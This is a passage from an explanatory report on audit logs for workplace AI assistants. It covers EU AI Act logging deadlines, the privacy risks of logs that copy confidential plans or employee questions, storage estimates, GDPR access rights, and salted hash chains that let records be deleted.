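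These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duty is to keep logs, and only for high-risk systems, although Clubic describes the Act as making audits of AI actions compulsory in December 2027. An assistant that estimates the cost of a redundancy plan probably isn't high-risk, but it probably would be if it also helped choose which employees to dismiss.

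### Private information in the logs

A full access log can expose the data that the access rules protect. If an AI system retrieves a confidential redundancy plan, a log that stores every retrieved passage will contain another copy of it, and even a list of titles would reveal that the plan exists. The log therefore needs its own permissions, like any other shared store.

Recording an object's identifier and version instead of its text avoids much of this. It also takes little space, since at 300 bytes per record the firm's 100,000 daily reads come to 30 megabytes a day, or 5.4 gigabytes over 180 days. An auditor who needs to read the plan can open it separately, which creates another access record. But the firm must keep old versions of the plan for as long as an auditor might need them.

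The records also contain information about the people who use the assistant. An employee might ask it how much sick leave the firm allows for depression, and a manager with access to the log could read the question. Mara's records would show when she works and how often she corrects her assistant, which the firm could use to judge her performance. To limit this, the firm can encrypt the questions and require a second person's approval to read them, while auditors use the rest of the record.

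Deleting the log altogether would harm the people whose data is in the store. Under the GDPR, employees can ask what the firm has done with their personal data and why. Van Binsbergen and colleagues point out that audit records can help the firm answer, though it must put them into language the employee can understand.

Hash chains make it harder to delete a record when the law requires deletion, because the auditor needs the record to recompute its code. The firm can instead store the records elsewhere and put only a code for each one in the chain, so that deleting a record leaves the chain intact. But if the only unknown part of a deleted record is which of the 500 employees read the plan, someone could compute the record's code with each name and find the match. Adding a long random number to each record before computing its code prevents this, as long as the firm deletes the number together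 with the record.
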